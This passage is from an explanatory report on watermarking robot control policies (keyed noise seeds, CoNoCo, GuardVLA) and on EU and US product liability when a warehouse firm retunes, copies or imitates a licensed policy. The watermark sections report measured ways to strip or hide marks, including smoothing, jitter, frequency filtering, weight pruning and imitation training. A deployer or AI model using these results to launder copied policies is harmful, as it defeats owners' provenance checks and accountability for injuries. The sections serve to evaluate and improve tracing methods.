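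Liu and colleagues designed a mark for models that turn random numbers into chunks of actions. In the formula a = F(z; o), they alter z before the model uses it:

z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr

Here r is a second set of random numbers, which the software derives from the secret key, a public identifier for the rollout and the position of the chunk. β sets the strength of the mark, from 0 to 1. If β is 0.6, an ordinary random number z of 0.5 and a keyed number r of 1.5 combine to give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3. The variance of the mixture is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as that of z, so the result looks like any other draw. The experiments used β = 1, which replaces z with r. The key also determines which chunks to mark, up to five in each rollout.

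The proof that the marked numbers look ordinary assumes that the numbers in r are independent. The experimental settings list four tones between 1 and 2 hertz in r, which is hard to reconcile with independence. However, a customer with a sealed package sees only the finished commands, and Liu and colleagues found that the mark's energy in those commands is spread across many frequencies.

To check a suspect robot, the owner works backwards from its commands:

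1. The owner runs the robot under authorised access and records the commands that reach the motors, together with the observations and the identifier for each rollout.
2. For each chunk that the key would have marked, a program searches for random numbers that would make the owner's own model produce the recorded commands. It minimises ‖P F(z; o) − y‖² / 2σ² + λ‖z‖² / 2. In this expression, y is the recorded commands, and P discards the channels that never reach a motor. The first term measures the mismatch, and the second penalises unlikely random numbers. The constants σ and λ set the balance between them.
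3. The program multiplies the recovered numbers by the corresponding numbers in r and adds the products. The total is large if the two sets match.
4. It repeats the comparison with 32 decoy keys. If the real key scores 14 and the decoys average 2 with a standard deviation of 4, the adjusted score is (14 − 2) / 4 = 3.
5. It adds the adjusted scores from several rollouts and compares the sum with a threshold that only 1 per cent of decoy sums exceed.

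The search in the second step is necessary because the recording lacks the channels that the robot does not use. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a marked chunk scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Accuracy was 0.49 when they ran the model in reverse without a guess for the missing channels, and 0.78 with the search.

### Why sixteen runs are better than one

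One rollout may contain only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up. Let d be the separation, the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked rollouts divided by their typical spread. Over n rollouts, the gap between the sums grows in proportion to n, but the random spread grows only in proportion to √n. The separation therefore becomes d√n, and at a 1 per cent false positive rate the chance of detecting the mark is

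Φ(d√n − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Rollouts | Detection if d = 1 | Detection if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | 37% | 9% |
| 16 | 95% | 37% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Halving the separation quadruples the number of rollouts the owner needs. A stricter threshold also requires more rollouts. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 95 per cent detection with d = 1 takes about 23 rollouts instead of 16. The law assumes that the rollouts are independent. Its predictions fitted the measured results closely in 165 of the 168 combinations of model, task set, interference and number of rollouts that Liu and colleagues examined.

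They tested the method in simulation on two models, π0.5 and LingBot-VA, each on a set of single-arm tasks and a set of two-arm tasks. With 16 rollouts and a nominal 1 per cent false positive rate, the detection rate was 1.00 in all four combinations. The effect on task success ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 7. If each rollout were one 30-second carton pick, as in the earlier example, 16 would take eight minutes.

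The false positive rate was sometimes too high. With LingBot-VA on the two-arm tasks, 2.0 per cent of individual unmarked rollouts and 2.4 per cent of groups of 16 exceeded the threshold. The model's ordinary actions slightly resembled the keyed pattern, and the decoy keys did not fully correct for this. Collecting more rollouts does not remove this kind of error. Liu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the method in legal disputes.

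Some changes to the commands can hide the mark. The single-arm version of π0.5 was the most vulnerable:

| Change to the commands | Detection with 16 rollouts | Detection with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moderate smoothing | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Strongest smoothing | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Strongest random jitter | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The strongest smoothing and jitter left the robot's success rate near 95 per cent, so a deployer could use them with little loss of performance. An honest integrator might also smooth commands to reduce wear on the joints. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the policy came from somewhere else, and it does not show that anyone tampered with the policy.

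Compressing the model can also make detection less reliable. Removing 30 per cent of the weights in the action-producing part of π0.5 reduced detection on the two-arm tasks to 0.56 with 16 rollouts, although it returned to 1.00 with 64. Delays are easier to handle because the program can correct for them by shifting the recording in time. On the single-arm tasks, this raised detection after a one-step delay from 0.28 to 1.00.

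### Telling one customer's copy from another's

An owner can give each customer a different key and later test which one a suspect robot carries. Liu and colleagues tried this with 33 candidate keys, where a random guess would be right 3 per cent of the time. From a single rollout of π0.5, the program ranked the correct key first 44 per cent of the time on the single-arm tasks and 23 per cent on the two-arm tasks. With 16 rollouts, it was right every time in all four combinations. It did almost as well when "none of these keys" was also a possible answer.

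Identification failed more easily than detection. With 16 rollouts of the compressed π0.5 on the two-arm tasks, the correct key ranked first in 54 per cent of cases. When the program could also return no key, it identified the correct one with confidence in only 3 per cent of cases.

A customer's key would help the owner trace a package that the warehouse firm passed to a neighbour, because the neighbour's robot would carry the firm's key. It would not expose the eleventh arm in variant C, which carries the same key as the ten licensed arms. The owner could issue a separate key for each arm, but an arm running a copy of the third arm's package would carry the third arm's key. Somebody would have to notice the same key on two arms, or count the arms in the building, to find the extra copy.

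### GuardVLA

Sun and colleagues designed GuardVLA for owners who release a model and later want to recognise versions that others have fine-tuned. The owner chooses a short secret message and uses it to add faint patterns to the training images. Training on these images leaves traces of the message in the weights. The owner also trains one model on unaltered images and another on images with random messages.

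Next, the owner trains a test module to tell the marked model from the other two. The module consists of a replacement projector, which turns image features into inputs for the language model, and a classifier, which replaces the component that produces actions. During an audit, the auditor swaps both parts into the suspect policy, and the classifier outputs the probability that the policy carries the mark for each set of images. The policy uses its original components in normal work.

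In simulation, marked versions of three VLAs had average scores between 99.7 and 100 per cent, while clean models and models with other messages scored at most 0.6 per cent. When the researchers fine-tuned a marked model on a different set of tasks, its score stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. In another comparison, the score after fine-tuning was 99.96 per cent. The mark also survived when they retrained a model to use one camera instead of two.

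Sun and colleagues give a proof of why moderate fine-tuning leaves the mark intact. Let G be the length of the largest training step direction, and S the sum of the learning rates. The weights can move by at most GS. If the classifier's output changes by at most L for each unit of movement, and the marked model starts with a margin of Δ over the others, the mark remains detectable as long as LGS < Δ/2. The proof does not give a value of L for a real VLA, so the experiments are better evidence.

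The high scores do not establish how often GuardVLA would wrongly flag an innocent developer's model. Each score averages many outputs from one model, so it counts as only one test case, and the experiments included only a handful of clean (unmarked) models. A simpler test module, without the replacement projector, gave the marked model 99.9 per cent but also gave 98 per cent to another developer-released clean model. The complete module scored that model correctly, but an owner would need to test many more independently trained policies before relying on a match.

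The method also takes more preparation. One set of training runs used about 228 hours of graphics-processor time for each of the three models, although training the test module afterwards took only 14 minutes. Giving each customer a different message would presumably require training a separate model for each one, whereas the keyed-seed method needs only a new key.

### Access, and control of the noise source

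| | CoNoCo | Keyed seed | GuardVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs, besides the secret | A clear recording of the robot, about 50 seconds long | The owner's model, and observations and commands from about 16 test runs | The ability to swap components inside the suspect policy |
| Help needed from the deployer | None, if footage exists | Permission to run and record the robot | Access to the policy's internal connections |
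| If the deployer replaces the noise source | The mark disappears | The mark disappears | The mark should remain |
| After fine-tuning | Not tested | Detection of 1.00 with 16 rollouts | Scores near 100% |

In the warehouse case, only CoNoCo might work from the security camera's existing footage. The keyed-seed method could use data from the day of the accident only if the firm had logged the camera images, commands and rollout identifiers. Otherwise the owner has to run the arm again, which shows only what it is running now. GuardVLA needs the most intrusive access, which a firm that had copied the weights would have little reason to grant without a court order. A sealed package would also have to allow the swap.

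CoNoCo and the keyed-seed method both work only if the deployer runs the noise source as the owner delivered it. Neither changes the weights, so someone who extracts them can run them with an ordinary random number generator, which removes the mark without reducing performance. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their main claims to packages in which the customer cannot replace the source of random numbers. The firm in variant C copied the whole package, so its copy would still carry the mark.

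An offline package also has to contain the key, or something equivalent, to generate keyed noise. A person who broke into the package could learn the key and add the mark to an unrelated policy. The keyed-seed forgery experiments do not cover this case, because they assume that the forger has to guess the key.

### Filtering and jamming

Even if a deployer cannot open the package, it can still alter the commands the package outputs. If the mark occupies a narrow frequency band, filtering out that band is an obvious way to remove it.

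Liu and colleagues tested filtering on a mark added directly to the commands, removing frequencies between 0.8 and 2.2 hertz, which covered the mark's band. Detection from a single rollout fell from 0.82 to 0.17 for π0.5 and from 0.95 to 0.18 for LingBot-VA. The filter changed the commands by less than the changes that had damaged task success in other tests. They cite this as a reason to put the mark in the random numbers instead. But the mark they filtered was a simple sine wave, not CoNoCo's coloured noise, so the result does not directly measure how vulnerable CoNoCo is to filtering.

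Amir and colleagues argue that filtering defeats its own purpose because it also removes useful movement. If 30 per cent of a policy's movement lies in the secret band, removing the band distorts the movement by roughly 30 per cent. In their example, an artificial signal had 60 per cent of its content in the band, and a strong filter distorted it by 37.5 per cent.

Owners are advised to put the mark in a frequency band that the policy uses little, because it is easier to detect there. But filtering out that band would remove the mark with little damage to the robot's performance. An owner therefore has to choose between a mark that is easy to detect and one that is hard to remove without harming performance.

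Chang and colleagues later filtered the coloured noise itself in a simulated navigation task. They deliberately chose a band that overlapped the robot's main movements and assumed that the attacker knew it. A mild filter reduced the share of messages read correctly from 100 to 22.5 per cent (guessing would give 12.5 per cent) and increased the robot's average distance from its goal by only 4.3 per cent. A stronger filter reduced accuracy to the level of guessing but increased the distance by 12.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to be right that filtering is a practical attack, though the attacker has to find the band first. Chang and colleagues say that someone without the key could find it by comparing the robot's movement with a recording of its unmarked movement.

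Adding random noise is a cruder attack, and how much it harms the robot's performance depends on the task. In the same navigation task, noise five times as strong as the mark reduced accuracy to 16.5 per cent and increased the average distance from the goal by only 0.5 per cent. In a simulated rocket landing, noise slightly weaker than the mark left every message readable but cut successful landings from 79.2 to 6.8 per cent. A picking arm could probably tolerate some noise while moving through open space, but much less as the gripper closes on a carton.

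Amir and colleagues also argued that nobody could cancel the mark without the key, because the mark's values would be unpredictable. Chang and colleagues, who include all three of the earlier researchers, now say that a trained program might learn to cancel part of it, because coloured noise changes gradually and its recent values give some information about the next one. They did not test such an attack.

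### Why imitation removes some marks

The imitation copy in variant D is the hardest to detect with a watermark. Liu and colleagues trained new policies on the outputs of watermarked ones and ran the new policies with ordinary random numbers. The keyed-seed detector scored 0.504 for π0.5 and 0.508 for LingBot-VA, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The keyed numbers change with every rollout and chunk and cannot be predicted from the camera images, which makes the mark hard to notice and also prevents the student from inheriting it. Suppose the original policy turns a joint at 0.42 radians per second in one recording and 0.38 in another, with the same carton in the same place. The student can learn that 0.40 is typical and that commands vary by about 0.02, but it cannot learn the order of the variations from the images. When it runs, it draws new variations of its own.

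CoNoCo would probably disappear for the same reason. Chang and colleagues expect a student policy to lose the pattern if it draws fresh noise at every step, but neither they nor Amir and colleagues tested this.

GuardVLA scored 100 per cent after distillation, but the student in that test started as a copy of the marked model, weights included, and trained for only 400 steps to match the original's internal signals and actions. The mark was already in the student, and the training failed to remove it. The warehouse firm's student would start from other weights and learn only from recorded images and commands. It might also have a different structure, in which case the test module would not fit. GuardVLA's result is therefore good evidence about cases where someone takes the weights and retrains them, but weak evidence about variant D.

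A mark can survive imitation if it depends on something the student can observe. Liu and colleagues tested a mark that chose one of 20, 80 or 160 fixed adjustments to the random numbers according to the robot's current position. The same position always led to the same adjustment, so a student could learn the resulting pattern. Detection scores after imitation were between 0.74 and 0.87. However, the marked random numbers no longer have the ordinary distribution, which makes the mark easier to discover, and the small set of adjustments allows far fewer distinct keys. This version might suit an owner who mainly fears imitation, but probably not one who needs to tell hundreds of customers apart.

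## Who counts as the maker of a copied or altered policy

Even after learning which policy moved the arm, the delivery driver still has to work out whom to sue. Strict product liability applies only to a product's maker and to a few companies that can stand in for the maker, such as importers. The makers are fairly easy to identify when a licensed policy runs unaltered on a licensed arm, but harder once the warehouse firm has sped the policy up, copied it or trained another policy to imitate it.

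The main European text is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and gives people, but not companies, a right to compensation for harm from defective products. The driver could claim for the broken wrist, and for a phone that the arm smashed unless they used the phone only for work. The haulage company could not claim for a dented van.

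### When the new rules start

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules. In one warehouse, the old rules could therefore apply to ten arms that the integrator installed in summer 2026, and the new rules to an eleventh that the firm starts up in January 2027.

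Many governments are late in transposing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament voted on its bill on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that it passed. The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

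In a country without a new law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The court would apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows.

### Policies, weights and open releases

Article 4(1) of the Directive settles that software is a product. The recitals in the version that the European Union's institutions prepared for adoption, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), count AI systems as software. Software is a product whether customers run it on their own device or reach it over a network, so both a sealed package and a hosted policy qualify. Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025) report in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a German collection of papers on the reform, that most legal writers already regarded software as a product under the 1985 rules.

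Recital 13 excludes information, including the "mere source code" of a program. A company that publishes only weights might argue that they are information until somebody loads them into a working system. This argument is weak for a sealed package, which runs as delivered, but a court could take it more seriously for bare weights on a public website.

The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is doubtful whether this covers openly released robot policies such as Physical Intelligence's π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1. Both developers are companies, and free supply can still be commercial. NVIDIA, for instance, sells processors that people use to run its models. However, recital 14's two examples of commercial supply are charging a price and collecting personal data for certain purposes, and a developer that does neither could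 argue that it is contributing to research.

The licence matters too. Recital 14 describes open-source licences as letting anyone freely run, copy, study, change and redistribute the software. NVIDIA's October 2025 licence may not qualify as open-source under that description, because it ends if a user removes a safety guardrail without replacing it.

If the exclusion applies, the driver can still claim from a manufacturer that built the free policy into a commercial product. A company that downloads a free policy may therefore take on all the strict liability for the policy's defects.

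### Makers, components and control

Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has somebody else design or make it, presents it under their own name, or makes it for their own use. A company that trains a policy for its own robot arms and never sells it is therefore a manufacturer. The bill behind Germany's new law, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), leaves out the words about own use only because its drafters thought the ordinary definition already covered such makers.

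A policy can be both a product and a component of a larger product. If a robot maker installs a defective policy in its arm, or agrees to someone else installing it, an injured person can claim from both the robot maker and the policy's maker. If someone installs the policy without the robot maker's agreement, only the policy's maker is liable, according to the German government. Building an arm that can run other companies' policies, or not forbidding them, does not by itself count as agreement.

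The Directive calls this kind of involvement "manufacturer's control". A maker has control if it makes or consents to additions, updates or changes, or if it can supply updates. The owner of a hosted policy has control for as long as the service runs. The owner of a sealed package probably keeps control while it can still send updates to the customer, even if the arm works offline.

A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. Control matters because Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the maker's control.

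The Directive does not require anyone to supply updates (recital 51), but an owner that could have supplied a necessary update may be liable for the resulting harm. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that a pattern printed on a carton makes the picking policy swing the arm wildly. An owner that can update the package but does nothing cannot defend itself by showing that the package met the standards of 2026. The German government interprets the rule the same way, and expects makers that keep control to follow scientific progress and correct defects as they become discoverable. If the owner sends a fix and the firm does not install it, the owner can use the defence again.

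The defence would not help with the wet-carton fault described earlier if the policy already had that fault on delivery. Issuing a correction would not worsen the owner's position, though, because a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

### Variant A: the licensed arm

When the policy runs as delivered, the policy owner is the manufacturer of the policy and the robot maker is the manufacturer of the arm. The integrator is probably the manufacturer of the complete installation. EU machinery law usually treats an industrial arm without a gripper or a task as partly completed machinery, and whoever turns it into a working machine takes on the manufacturer's duties.

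The integrator could contest its own role by arguing that the warehouse firm designed the installation and merely had it built, which would make the firm a manufacturer under Article 4(10). The firm has a good defence if it bought a finished installation, because the integrator then placed that installation on the market by supplying it, and Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market. The defence is weaker if the firm bought the parts itself and hired the integrator by the hour, because then nobody supplied the complete machine and the firm put it into service.

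If the policy owner is based outside the EU, the driver can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Failing that, the driver can ask a distributor, such as an integrator that resold the policy, to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. A distributor that does not answer within a month becomes liable.

### Variant B: the faster arm

In variant B, the firm made a licensed arm move faster than the owner and the integrator intended. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. Recital 40 extends this to software changes, so the firm can count as one without physically altering the arm.

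Under the Directive, a change is "substantial" if it meets the test for a substantial change in product safety law. Where that law has no test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

For industrial robots, the relevant safety law will be the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under its stricter test, an unforeseen change is substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety controls or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The older Machinery Directive, which applies until then, has no such definition, so a change treated as substantial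 in December 2026 could fall short of the test in February 2027.

| Change to the arm | The Directive's own test | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, and a simple fixed fence is enough to keep people out of the longer stopping distance | Probably substantial | Probably not |
| Faster, and people must still reach the bench, so the arm needs a light barrier wired into its safety controls | Probably substantial | Probably substantial |
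| Faster, and the base needs strengthening to stop the arm tipping | Probably substantial | Probably substantial |
| Slower, with no new hazard | Not substantial | Not substantial |

A fixed fence would get in the way at a packing bench where drivers come for signatures, so the second row is the closest to variant B. The firm cannot avoid becoming a manufacturer by leaving out the light barrier, because its status depends on the protection the faster arm requires.

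The words "puts it into service" are also a problem. The Directive defines this as the first use of a product that nobody had placed on the market before. The integrator had already supplied the licensed arm, and the firm did not sell it to anyone after speeding it up. Read literally, Article 8(2) might not cover a company that modifies a machine and keeps using it. The recitals, however, treat a substantially modified product as a new one and, for software changes, count it as entering service at the moment of the change. Courts will probably adopt this reading, but recitals explain a directive's articles and cannot override them, so the firm's lawyers could still argue for the literal one.

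If the policy owner consented to the retuning, the change took place within the owner's control. The firm that retuned the policy then does not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the owner cannot plead that the defect arose after delivery. A clause that forbids retuning therefore protects the owner from liability for defects introduced by retuning, as well as from lost income. It is less clear whether a general permission to fine-tune counts as consent to every change a customer might make, including dangerous ones.

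A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that the change did not affect. If the driver's wrist broke because a badly made gripper came loose at normal speed, the firm could use this defence. The defence would be much harder to use if the arm hit the driver because it could not stop in time.

### Variant C: the exact copy

The firm itself is probably a manufacturer in variant C, because it set up the eleventh arm without the integrator and so made the complete installation for its own use. The firm could contest this if it had bought an arm that was already a finished machine and changed only the software. The driver would then have to show that the change was a substantial modification. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components it installed, so the firm cannot avoid liability by showing that the fault was in the policy it copied.

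It is much harder to say whether the policy owner is also liable, which matters most if the firm is insolvent. The owner developed the policy and is certainly its manufacturer in the ordinary sense. But Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer that proves it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. It is unclear whether selling the original counts as placing the eleventh arm's copy on the market.

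The owner can point out that placing on the market means the first supply of a product in the EU, and that it never supplied this copy to anyone. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, applies the phrase to each individual product, not to a type of product. Recital 49 also exempts a maker if somebody else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the maker's will. The owner could say that companies manufacture software by duplicating it, and that here the firm made the duplicate without permission. In *Veedfald* (2001), a case on the 1985 directive, the EU Court of Justice also excluded uses contrary to the producer's intention, though its example was an unfinished product.

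The driver can reply that the product is the policy, not each file that contains it. A hosted service may run hundreds of arms from one set of weights, with no separate copy for each customer, and the Directive still treats it as a product. On this view, the owner placed the policy on the market with its first sale. The German federal government describes the exemption as covering products that a third party removes from the manufacturing process, and this policy had already left that process with the owner's consent. The Court of Justice also interprets the exemptions narrowly.

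Comparisons with physical goods support both sides. If a thief steals a car from its buyer and the brakes fail because of a defect, the manufacturer is still liable, but it did sell that car. If a counterfeiter copies the manufacturer's brake pads, the manufacturer is not liable for the copies, but the counterfeiter chose the materials and may have introduced the defect. The eleventh copy is an extra item, like the counterfeit pads, but any defect in its weights came from the owner, just as the stolen car's defect came from the manufacturer.

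The owner's reading also makes the driver's claim depend on details that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose the firm had moved the package to the eleventh arm's computer and deleted the original, or had connected the eleventh arm to a computer that already held a licensed package. The only package in use would then be one the owner had sold, and the owner would find it hard to claim the exemption, even though the weights, the breach of licence and the injury would be the same.

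For this reason, the driver's argument seems slightly stronger when the firm copied a policy that the owner had already sold in the EU. The owner has a much better case if somebody stole an unreleased policy from its servers, because the owner never put that policy on the market. No court has yet applied the new Directive, and there seems to be no published ruling on this question under the old one and no commentary that addresses it directly. The Bundesregierung's explanation of the exemption does not mention copies made after a sale.

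The German bill replaces "placed on the market" in this exemption with a phrase meaning "put into circulation", so that a foreign manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that an importer brought its product into the EU. If an American owner sold its policy only in the United States and a pirated copy injured someone in Germany, the owner could argue that it never placed anything on the EU market. The German wording would weaken this defence.

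Even if the owner lost the argument about the exemption, the driver would still have to show that the policy was defective. If the arm swung too wide because the firm mounted the camera ten centimetres too low, the fault was in the installation, and Article 11(1)(f) exempts a component maker when the design of the larger product caused the defect. The owner might also argue that nobody should have to design for unlicensed use, since one recital links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". But the arm injured the driver while it was being used to pick cartons near people, which is a lawful and predictable use whether or not the firm had paid for the copy.

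### Variant D: the imitation copy

The firm is most clearly a manufacturer in variant D, because it trained the imitation policy for its own use and was the first to run it. Nobody had placed this policy on the market before, so the textual difficulties of variants B and C do not arise. The firm also cannot plead that it lacked the expertise to find the defect. Article 11(1)(e) protects a maker only if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect.

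The driver might try to hold the original owner liable by arguing that its recorded commands were a raw material or component of the imitation. This would probably fail because, as Clemens Danda observes in the opening chapter of the collection by Ebers and colleagues, the legislators chose not to classify data as a product, a raw material or a component. The imitation is also not a modification of the original, which still exists unchanged on the licensed arms.

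The answer could change depending on how the firm trained the copy. If it started with the owner's weights and adjusted them, as Sun and colleagues did in their distillation test of GuardVLA, the copy would still contain much of the original product, and the dispute would resemble variants B and C. If the firm started with an open policy such as π0, the publisher of that policy might be liable as the maker of a component, unless the open-source exclusion applies.

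The firm's strict liability is therefore clearest in the variant where the policy owner may have the weakest complaint, because the licence may not have forbidden training on the policy's outputs.

### The AI Act

The AI Act has its own rule for deployers that alter a system. Article 25 makes a deployer the "provider", with the duties of the system's developer, in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
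- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A policy that only picks cartons is probably not high-risk. But if the firm took down a fence and relied on the policy to detect people and stop the arm, the policy would be performing a safety function, which could make it high-risk and make the firm its provider.

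Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, although it usually has to cooperate with the new one. Danda sees a conflict with the Product Liability Directive, under which the first maker can remain liable for a defect that appears in any reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that defines its product's purpose narrowly might limit its responsibility further than liability law is meant to allow. In the warehouse case, the better view is that the two sets of rules serve different purposes. The AI Act determines who must carry out assessments and keep records, and it would be odd if the driver lost a claim against the policy owner because those duties had passed to the firm.

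Becoming a provider could still make the firm easier to sue, because recital 13 of the Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws. In the same reform, negotiators agreed in May 2026 to regulate AI in machinery mainly through machinery law. The Machinery Regulation will therefore probably affect the warehouse firm sooner and more than Article 25. Under that regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine must assess its risks, prepare the technical documents and declare that it meets the safety requirements, as if it had built the machine.

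### Software and altered products in US law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, defines a product mainly as tangible property. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held under New Jersey law that an algorithm for assessing criminal defendants before trial was not a product. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

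A policy inside a robot is a simpler case, because the robot is plainly a product and faulty control software can make it defective. The owner of a separately licensed policy can more easily argue that it supplied only software rather than a product.

American law also treats later changes differently, traditionally making a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production process, and a worker's hand went through the hole and was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design that had been safe until the employer altered it. Variant B is similar, since the firm took a machine that was safe at one speed and ran it at another.

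That defence has limits. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of a foreseeable modification. Some other states allow design claims if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. An owner that knows customers often speed up its policy therefore has a weaker defence than one with no reason to expect that change.

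US and EU law differ most in how they treat the warehouse firm. American strict liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the firm does neither when it retunes, copies or trains a policy for its own arms. In all four variants, the driver would usually have to prove that the firm was careless, whereas under the Directive the firm could be strictly liable in B, C and D.

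An American court would probably also reject strict liability for the policy owner in variant C. The closest comparison is generic drugs, which contain the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug but come from another company. Most US courts refuse to hold the brand-name company liable for injuries from a generic pill, because it did not make or sell that pill. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), where the generic maker had to use the brand-name company's warning label, but that claim was for negligence, not strict liability. The driver would find that argument harder to make, because no law required the firm to copy the policy.

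## When the deployer is at fault

In an American court, the delivery driver will usually have to prove that the warehouse firm was negligent. A driver in Europe can make the same claim, because the Product Liability Directive leaves national negligence law in place. The driver must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that they suffered damage a court can compensate. Breach and causation are usually difficult to prove in a robot accident.

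### Duty and damage

An analysis by the California Legislature restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care or skill in managing their property. The firm chose where to put the arm and let drivers come to the bench, so it would struggle to deny that it owed them a duty. It also could not plausibly claim that a broken bone was unforeseeable. Manufacturing Dive reports that researchers found 77 robot-related incidents in US workplace safety data for 2015 to 2022, which caused 93 injuries, including fractures and finger amputations.

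In most places it doesn't matter that the driver works for another company. According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *Le v. Meijer Inc* (2026), an appeals court revived a claim against the retailer Meijer by a forklift operator employed by another company. The court found genuine disputes over whether Meijer was negligent and whether its negligence caused the injury.

Some of these claimants would find it harder to recover in California, where a company that hires a contractor generally passes on responsibility for the safety of the contractor's workers. In *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2022), a federal judge dismissed a suit against TikTok and ByteDance by people employed by other companies. If the warehouse firm hired the haulage company, it could try the same defence. Under exceptions that California recognises, the driver could reply that the firm kept control of the arm and used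 it carelessly, or that the arm was a hidden danger the haulage company could not have discovered.

Damage is easy to establish here because the driver's medical bills, lost wages and pain all count. If the arm had narrowly missed, the driver would generally have no claim, however careless the firm had been.

### How a deployer can be careless

A well-known American test of carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

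B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of an injury, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a visit from the integrator costs $3,000 and cuts the chance of a serious injury over the arm's life from 2 to 0.5 per cent. If such an injury costs $400,000, the visit prevents an expected loss of $6,000, so a careful firm would pay for it. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the probabilities exactly, but it shows why a firm will find it hard to justify omitting a cheap precaution.

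Running a policy outside its instructions is often good evidence of a breach. After a laser-guided vehicle killed a warehouse worker, investigators in Washington State advised employers to write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures and recommended training and spot checks, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. But some instructions protect only the owner's business. If the manual told the firm to buy its cartons from an approved supplier, using other cartons of the same size and weight would not be careless.

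Removing a limit is harder to defend, because somebody usually set it for a reason. In variant B, the firm made the arm faster, so the arm needs more room to stop. A court would look at whether the firm made this change carefully, by measuring the new stopping distance, moving the floor line and testing the arm before anyone came near it.

Skipping an update is only sometimes careless. A new version can change how an arm moves, so a firm that waits a week to test it may be more careful than one that installs it at once. Waiting six months is much harder to justify if the policy's owner has warned that the old version can swing into people. A firm can also be careless if it doesn't ask where a policy came from and the answer would have revealed a danger.

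Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against strict liability for all harm from AI, which some legal writers want because they doubt that negligence law works for systems whose workings nobody can read. Henderson objects partly because an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot carry very different risks, and adds that negligence and product liability have a long record of adapting to new technology. The argument works well for deployers in variants B and C, since a driver doesn't need to explain the policy's weights to prove that the firm removed a limit or skipped a safety check. It is weaker for variant A, where a negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care and the arm still swung at the driver.

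### Why an unlicensed copy does not prove negligence

The driver's lawyer might argue that a firm that broke the law by copying a policy must have been careless. American courts often treat breaking a safety law as a breach of duty, but only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The classic example is an English case, *Gorris v Scott* (1874), in which sheep washed overboard because the shipowner had not provided the pens required by law. The shipowner was not liable, because the pens were meant to stop disease spreading.

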